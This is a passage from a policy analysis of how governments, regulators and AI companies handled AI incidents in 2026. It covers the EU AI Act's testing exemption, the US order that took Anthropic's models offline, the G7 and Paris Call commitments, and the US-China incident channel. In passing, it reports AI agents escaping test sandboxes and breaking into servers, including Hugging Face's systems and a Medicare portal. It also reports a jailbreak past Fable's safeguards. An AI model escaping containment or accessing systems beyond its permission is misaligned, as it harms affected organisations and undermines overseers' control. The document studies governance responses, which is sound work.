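Some legal experts think the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during internal tests. The companies could use this as a defence, but the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This way around the exemption makes practical sense, since an agent that takes over a company's servers does the same harm whether or not it was for sale. Its legal basis is less certain. OpenAI did not set out to test anything in the real world, and a court would have to decide whether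 an accidental escape counts as real-world testing or ends the exemption in some other way.

The Commission would also have to show an effect in Europe. Hugging Face is an American company, which may be why the Commission asked both developers whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

Whether the exemption applies could also depend on the type of model. It fits the prototype that did most of the damage rather well, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is harder to describe as pre-market research, because OpenAI sold that model to customers. But OpenAI was running it without the safeguards that customers get, and could call that version experimental.

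Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the incidents could be a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would let the Commission examine what OpenAI and Anthropic did before anything escaped, such as how they checked the sandbox and who watched the logs. Those steps are more useful to examine, but they are part of the testing phase, where the official had said the Commission would not apply the rules. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to choose between these arguments or reconcile them, and the companies may well challenge the result in court.

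### The order of 12 June

The American case moved much faster. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 had few safeguards, and only selected members of Project Glasswing could use it. Through this project, Anthropic lets companies and public bodies use its models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale.

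Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

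The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports both accounts. A government official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to withdraw the model and the administration then acted reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026).

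The formal order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a government licence to give any foreign national access to the two models, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access to both models for everyone.

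The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told reporters that the reason was the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that other available models could do the same. It later reported that every model it tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder.

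Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it asked, and the government has not published its own. Officials had some grounds for alarm. Anthropic had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and Fable was the same model with safeguards added, so a report that somebody had bypassed them was worth taking seriously. But the report needed a technical check, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could do. Herrera and Nolan do not mention CAISI among those who discussed the order. When CAISI did test the old and new safeguards, it agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

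### Who had a say

Nearly everyone who took part before the order was an American official or executive. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reported that Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined the talks with Anthropic. At least five companies besides Amazon had warned senior officials. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

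None of the participants named in these accounts represented a foreign government or Glasswing's foreign members. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so it knew something about the point in dispute, but nothing in the accounts indicates that it took part in the decision.

### South Korea's ten days with Mythos

On 3 June South Korea's science ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public body, was joining Glasswing. According to Reuters' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*, Glasswing's expansion included about 150 organisations, among them Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, in more than 15 countries.

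KISA, an ally's cyber-defence agency, and the three companies lost access to the model overnight, about ten days after gaining it. Two days later, a ministry official said that the government was in contact with Anthropic and still establishing the facts, and that a group led by the presidential National Security Office was discussing what to do, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘미토스 수출통제’ AI 장벽 세운 미국…사이버보안 공동 대응 막힌 한국*.

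The US administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly SK Telecom, which officials suspected of ties to China. The company denies having such ties. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access at the government's request, shortly before the general order.

On 17 June, with both models still offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's science ministry, according to a Tom's Hardware report reposted on SoylentNews. The memorandum named SK Telecom among Anthropic's local partners. An Anthropic executive told reporters he was very confident the models would be back in the coming days, and they came back two weeks later.

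American organisations had priority when access was restored. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls altogether, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored Mythos to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about the wider group of domestic and foreign Glasswing partners. No one needed an export licence any more, but the foreign partners' access still depended on talks between Anthropic and the US government, in which they took no part.

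### What a company or a regulator can promise

Anthropic could give KISA access to Mythos but could not guarantee that the access would last, because the US government could end it with a letter, even after approving a partner. This resembles what Putnam calls involuntary defection, since Anthropic wanted to keep its promise and had to break it. Similarly, in the port case, if the developer promised Chile a repaired agent by Monday, its host government could forbid the delivery on Sunday. Chile would be wise to ask whether the developer needs its government's permission and to get that permission in writing, but Washington's actions in June suggest that even written permission might not last.

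The Commission can compel OpenAI to answer questions, which no developer or foreign minister can do. But if Sam Altman offered Commissioner Virkkunen better sandboxes in exchange for an end to the inquiry, she could not accept on the spot. The AI Act allows a provider to offer commitments in a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. The Commission can then make them binding and close that part of the matter, but only through a formal decision. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. These steps protect the company, and the commissioner has no power to waive them.

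Lutnick had far more room to bargain. He imposed, loosened and lifted the controls by letter. In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity to it, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refuses more harmless requests. An official who can lift an order in exchange for commitments is useful in a crisis, but he will seek the commitments his own government wants. The agreement with Anthropic, as reported, includes no promise to KISA or any other foreign partner.

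### Speed, legal authority and their price

The main argument for acting alone is speed. Fable was offline about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, each day of consultation would have given attackers another day to use it, and telling 150 organisations in 15 countries about it might have spread it further. Also, only a government with power over the developer can take a model offline everywhere at once, which Korea could not have done.

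The other argument is clear legal authority, which fits Brussels better than Washington. A statute sets out the Commission's powers, though nobody yet knows whether they extend to a laboratory. The Commerce Department did not publish the legal basis for its letter to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as a 2018 law under which the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department had regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never against all foreigners. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) notes that it is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on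 very shaky legal ground". Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, which left the question open.

Washington acted within hours, though its authority to do so was doubtful. The European Commission had firmer authority but took months. The delay mattered less because OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped the tests themselves in July, leaving nothing urgent to halt. But the Commission could not be relied on to stop an ongoing incident.

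The June order mainly harmed people who had no part in making it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners, the people Glasswing was meant to equip. Hugging Face had faced a milder version of this problem when safety filters locked it out of commercial models during an attack. It advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines beforehand, and governments drew a similar lesson from the June order. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned of the risks of depending on a handful of AI tools, and the head of Upstage, a Korean AI company, called for as much self-reliance as possible, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. Upstage is competing for government support to build a national model,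 so it had an interest in that conclusion. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington might switch it off.

Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings by the Commission could worsen relations with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. That could make Washington less willing to help when the EU needs it in an incident.

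The Commerce Department could have avoided some of the harm in June without acting more slowly. It could have notified allied governments on Friday evening, which would have spared the Korean ministry two days of guessing. It could also have written a narrower order. According to Tech Policy Press, the department's letter of 26 June let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. The government already had most of such a list on 12 June, because it had approved 111 Glasswing partners, many of them abroad.

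## Leaders and company executives at one table in Évian and Paris

On 17 June 2026, five days after the US order that took Anthropic's models offline, Dario Amodei and President Trump attended the same meeting in the French Alps. President Emmanuel Macron of France was hosting the summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in Évian-les-Bains, and had invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the invitation unprecedented. In November, Macron brought governments and companies together again, this time to agree on a joint text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

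Such a meeting puts the company, its host government and some of the affected governments in one room. In principle, this could prevent a repeat of what had just happened to South Korea, where Anthropic had offered something that only Washington could guarantee.

### The lunch in Évian

About a dozen company heads came, according to European Interest's *Macron urged collaboration on AI among democracies*. They included Sam Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) also lists Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere. The executives met Trump, Mark Carney of Canada and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. France had also involved five partner countries in the summit, including South Korea.

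The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The supplier, the government that had blocked access and at least one government that had lost it were all at the summit, but the result was a statement by Macron that he expected progress in the coming weeks. Washington lifted the controls two weeks later, after settling the terms with Anthropic alone. Part of the dispute was whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which nobody can establish in a short meeting.

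The written results were modest. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. They also told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the most advanced models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They talked about sharing information on incidents, but no report of the summit mentions a duty to notify, a deadline, a penalty or any text that the executives signed. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not refer to the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's existing voluntary framework for companies to report how they manage AI risks.

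At the lunch, Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He proposed an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate.

### Who signed in Paris

Macron chaired the second meeting on 9 November, with about 50 participants in Paris and on video. He wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", in a post that appears in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The list of signatories is shorter than that suggests. News reports also disagree about it, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the governments that endorsed the text. The French presidency names six governments, and Japan is not one of them, according to dpa-AFX's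 *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. The Canadian prime minister's office gives the same six and adds the names of the companies and civil society groups, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces. The first signatories were:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
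- **Civil society groups:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

The leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part without signing, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Executives from seven companies attended, so at least three of the ten companies that signed had no executive there. Others can still sign the Call.

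Downing Street's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions an offer of the UK AI Security Institute's expertise but not a signature. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). That position may be why Japan stayed out, though she did not say so.

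Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, while Microsoft signed the declaration but not the Accord. A government therefore has to check both lists to find out what a developer has promised. The French presidency's list of participants also contains no EU officials, although the Commission is the one body in Europe that can fine developers under the AI Act. In the port case, none of the four governments concerned (Chile, Portugal, Ireland and the United States) would be a signatory.

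### What they promised

The Call contains promises by developers, by governments and by both together. The first column below follows the French presidency's statement as summarized in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

| Promise | Who can carry it out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks | Each company | A deadline |
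| Developers will make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models | Each company, unless its host government restricts access | A deadline; a firm right to test |
| Developers will set up ways to interrupt their models | Each company | A common level of risk at which a model must stop |
| Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and a shared public repository | Companies and testing institutes | A deadline |
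| Signatories will strengthen early warning and notification of serious incidents | Companies and governments | A deadline for each notice; an agreed mechanism, which they will only study |
| Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders | Mostly legislatures and courts | The laws themselves |
| Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments, in some cases with new laws | A deadline |

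The French presidency's statement includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text also sets no common risk limits and provides for outside testing only "where appropriate". OpenAI could therefore again wait 29 days before notifying Australia without missing any deadline in the Paris Call.

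The six leaders who signed had the formal authority to negotiate a treaty but chose a non-binding text, perhaps partly because companies can't be parties to an ordinary treaty and several of the promises would need a parliament's approval to become law. Their choice also shows that including people with broad authority doesn't by itself produce large commitments.

The Call's promise to share standardised test results might still help a government like Chile's, which cannot examine a model itself. The signatories also want to build on an existing network of public institutes that work on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had no objection to the content of the statement, but that no regulators would follow it up and voluntary standards had not worked before.

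### Wider membership

Chile did have a seat at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, and companies, academics and civil society groups also attended. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded it. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

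The Dialogue had little authority. The General Assembly has so far given it a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The 40-member scientific panel that reports to it made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought these would politicise its evidence. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. An official of that rank couldn't order a developer to stop a model. Some participants in a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise still saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI. That is a reason to hold such a forum, but an annual meeting cannot handle an incident.

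Twenty-two countries issued a declaration on AI on 21 September, but neither the United States nor China joined it. The UN panel estimates that the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, so the 22 countries together can have at most about a tenth. Their governments can protect their own networks and make rules for their own markets, but they would have to ask the US or Chinese government, or the companies directly, to stop most of the leading models at the source.

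### What a chief executive can promise on the spot

A chief executive runs a company with powers delegated by its board, and can usually promise anything staff could start doing the next day. That includes halting a model, notifying a government, preserving logs, sending engineers to a briefing and paying for an outside investigation. If Altman had promised at Évian that OpenAI would report any break-in within 48 hours, he could have given the instruction during the lunch, and Australia might have heard about the Medicare breach in August.

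Executives need their board's approval for some promises, such as a long shutdown that costs the company much of its revenue, or an agreement that lets an outside body decide when the model may restart. The companies in the White House Accord may have given no firm date for their board committees to meet because directors have to set up such a committee and agree to serve on it.

Other promises depend on the government of the company's home country. On the day of the lunch, Amodei needed a licence from the Commerce Department to give any European official access to Mythos 5. Trump's government could have granted the licence, but it could not have repaired the safeguards that worried it. A promise of safe access therefore required both Amodei and Trump, and probably a technical institute to check the repair before either of them made the promise.

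An executive also cannot promise what a rival will do, which is a problem when several companies' models share a weakness. If the port agent got in by a method that agents from two other developers could also use, Chile would want all three companies to stop, but each would fear losing customers to the others if it stopped alone. The three executives could solve this by agreeing to a joint halt, but that agreement could be illegal in the United States.

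### Joint promises and antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to withhold a product could well be one. Good intentions are a poor defence, as the Supreme Court showed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' society had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected this argument and held that competitors who think competition is too dangerous in their field must make that case to Congress.

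On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and similar public statements are rather weak evidence of one. A company may also lawfully stop its own model if it decides independently that the model is unsafe. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of any conversation about stopping together, which could delay the response to an emergency by hours.

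Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may have had different kinds of work in mind. Companies can probably warn each other about a flaw, or agree on how to test for it, at fairly low legal risk. A joint halt restricts what customers can buy, so the case for a waiver is stronger there. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

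Guidance would also have limits. The Justice Department can announce that it won't prosecute a certain kind of agreement, but this doesn't prevent private customers from suing or bind competition authorities in Europe. Only Congress can give full protection under American law. The three developers in the port case would be safer if a government with the necessary power ordered each of them to stop. Each would then be obeying an order and wouldn't have to rely on the others' word.

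### Whether companies should have a seat

The case for seating developers rests on what they know and control. OpenAI alone had the records of what its agent did in the Medicare case, and it alone could stop the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Governments that meet without the developer may spend their first hours guessing at facts that an engineer could supply in ten minutes. (The United States and China nonetheless left companies out of their AI talks.)

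But a developer also has an interest in how serious the incident appears, who pays and how soon sales resume. OpenAI's wrong assurance to Services Australia about credentials could have been an honest mistake, but it favoured the company, and the agency had no quick way to check it. Companies can also influence the rules that come out of a meeting. The Paris Call's passage on liability is meant to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. Companies can fairly ask for that certainty, but the list of signatories includes no representative of people harmed by an AI incident to argue about the terms.

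Excluding companies would not remove commercial interests from the talks, because a government with money or jobs at stake has its own reasons to treat developers leniently. Global News reports that shortly before Canada signed the Call, Carney announced that his government would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, which also signed. Australia wants OpenAI's data centres.

Many Americans also distrust both companies and the government on AI. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. In the survey, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The survey covers only one country and predates the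 incidents of 2026, and Pew did not ask respondents who should attend a crisis meeting. The results give some support to having independent experts check what companies report, but they do not support excluding companies from the talks.

Altman's appeal at Évian suggests a workable division of roles, in which developers supply facts and make promises about their own models, and governments decide the rules. Jason Kwon had roughly that role when he appeared before the Australian inquiry. He could speak for OpenAI but had no vote on the inquiry's recommendations.

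## The US-China AI dialogue and its incident channel

Most of the leading AI models come from companies in the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other. Company heads had joined the leaders at Évian and in Paris, but the delegates named in accounts of the US-China talks are all government officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, are also their countries' chief trade negotiators.

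### Who spoke for each side

The first official talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report that the US sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade.

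The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, but several technology agencies took part in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. One of them was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US export controls on chips. Technical experts could not have settled either complaint. The two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

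In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump returned to the White House, the second round of talks did not go ahead as planned, according to Fudan University. MacCarthy and Schonander say interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws.

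| Meeting | For the United States | For China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Chhabra (White House) and Center (State Department) | Foreign ministry officials, with technology agencies in support | An exchange of views |
| Beijing, May 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| Trade talks in the US, 20 September 2026 | Bessent | He Lifeng | First session of the dialogue; agreement on an emergency line |
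| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump | Xi | Public endorsement of the dialogue and the channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Xi | A promise of more cooperation on AI; a shared position on military decisions |

After the Beijing summit, the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry announced only that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump told Fox News that they had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to set any while the two countries were competing.

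In early September, shortly before the talks, China was still deciding who would represent it. Sources told Reuters that He Lifeng might lead, but that China was also considering Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates its technology and AI policy (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The science and technology officials Michael Kratsios and Yin Hejun might also attend. In the end, He Lifeng met Bessent, his usual counterpart in trade talks. The two have similar rank and deal with the same subjects, which avoided the mismatch at Geneva, but neither is an expert on AI.

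Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, also helped prepare the talks by sounding out Chinese counterparts about American proposals. A private go-between cannot commit the United States, which is useful at that stage because either government can drop an idea without breaking a promise.

### Two texts of one agreement

The US and Chinese governments each published an account of the September summit. The American account is the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*. This section takes its wording from Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which appears to reprint the fact sheet. The Chinese account is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

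On the main points the two texts match almost word for word. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and for a bilateral communication channel for incidents. They differ in three places:

- **The name.** The American text has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", and reports that the two leaders agreed to use this term. The Chinese text has "AI" throughout and no such agreement.
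- **The date.** The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.
- **The stage reached.** In the American text the two countries have "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese text they agree to establish it.

Only the first difference could matter in an incident. Most specialists use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, which would exclude the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The Trump administration uses the word for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But a duty officer who gets a message about an "SI incident" should not have to work that out.

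Trump and Xi had full authority to bind their countries, and they used it to promise that a channel would exist. Neither text requires anyone to send a message through it.

China's commerce ministry said the dialogue is part of the existing trade consultations and the agreement on AI was one result of that round, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The same round produced tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction.

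### Shenzhen and the November session

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out his aims for the next meeting. He wanted the two sides to share methods of testing models and to create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent reported no progress on the incident channel in Reuters' account of the interview,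 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

The dialogue session was scheduled separately from this summit, though some outlets treated the leaders' meeting as the AI talks. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the session for 27 November, a week after Trump left. The report appeared beforehand, when officials were still discussing the agenda and who would take part, so it cannot show whether the session took place or who attended.

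### What a finance minister and a vice premier can settle

Unlike technical officials, Bessent and He can get a decision from their presidents. They agreed on the channel on a Sunday, and Trump and Xi had endorsed it by the end of the week. The two officials can also decide which ministries will run the channel and tell reluctant departments to cooperate. During an incident, they could ask their presidents not to retaliate while engineers work out what happened.

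They can't settle what an engineer would need to know. Suppose the agent in the port case had entered the scheduling system of a port in Ningbo instead of one in Chile. Somebody would have to compare the logs from both countries and establish whether one agent or several got in, whether any are still active and whether the developer's repair works. Staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face did this kind of work in July when they compared stolen credentials. Technical officials from the two governments could also agree in advance on a form for notices, a severity scale and the records each side should keep. But they can't promise that their governments will share secret information or that their armed forces will wait.

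Bessent's mandate also has gaps within the US government. CAISI, the US institute that tests models, belongs to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. In November Bessent publicly blamed that department for failing to put a company suspected of chip smuggling on a trade blacklist, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He later played down the quarrel, saying they were all committed to following the president's instructions. That may well be enough in a crisis, but it means Trump could have to settle a disagreement between the two departments.

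Having trade negotiators lead the AI talks also exposes the talks to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint reports that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. China threatened countermeasures. The leaders still met and promised more cooperation on AI, but either side could use the channel as leverage in a worse dispute. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping export controls out of the AI talks, which is hard to do when the same two people lead both.

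They also recommend pairing senior officials with technical experts on both sides. The experts would meet regularly to exchange methods of testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. Each government would then adopt whatever it found useful, regardless of what the other did. Such an exchange needs very little authority, because nobody commits to anything. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more from the dialogue, including agreements that put some limits on AI development in both countries. Experts without a mandate couldn't negotiate such agreements.

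The modest version seems more realistic for now. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Any agreement that limited American models would therefore have failed at home, in Putnam's sense, however well Bessent and He got on.

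### Staffing, threshold and follow-up

Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the leaders met. Bessent had said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, but the two sides have not agreed on what "serious" means. They had earlier discussed notifying each other of incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

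Experts have suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

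The Medicare case shows how much these thresholds differ. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese portal for health statistics in the same way, the United States would have had to notify China under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's, because the agent did little damage. Under a national security threshold, the answer would depend on who applied it, since American officials might see a failed search for statistics where Chinese officials might see an American program on a government server.

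A low threshold gives earlier warning but produces more messages. If even a tenth of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI had warned by October had been in China, the channel would have been used often, and its staff would have needed a way to mark urgent messages. A high threshold produces fewer messages, but the first may arrive after the hospital has shut down.

Staffing the channel depends partly on language skills and expertise. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Like the duty officer that Australia lacked, these people would need advance authorisation. Theirs would cover confirming that a message has arrived, answering basic questions and waking the right official. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems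 or similarly critical infrastructure.

The most important gap may concern what a country can expect after it receives an alert. China might want the United States to stop the model, hand over logs or just confirm that no government agency was behind the intrusion. Each request would go to a different body, and the two governments have not published a commitment to meet any of them.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support is not enough and that, without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise next steps, the result would be "a channel rather than a process".

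### From a developer's log to a foreign ministry

A government can send a warning only if it knows about the incident. In the Ningbo version of the port case, the developer's engineers in California would probably be the first Americans to know. No general federal law would require them to tell Washington, and the California office that receives incident reports does not have to pass them on. If the developer called CAISI voluntarily, CAISI would have to find whoever runs the American end of the channel. The warning could then reach Beijing in seconds, but somebody there would still have to contact the port.

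China has rules on reporting incidents and a regulator, the CAC, with authority over its developers, but those developers may not know how others are using their models. Almost all Chinese models are open-source, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, so anyone can download one and change it without its maker's knowledge or control. If a criminal in a third country used such a copy against an American hospital, the Chinese company and government might have nothing to report. Bessent's phrase about incidents involving a country's own models would be hard to apply here, because it isn't clear whether the copy still counts as China's.

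Triolo concludes that both governments first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents. Chen quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, as saying that the Chinese side was concerned about whether Washington regulates the most advanced models enough.

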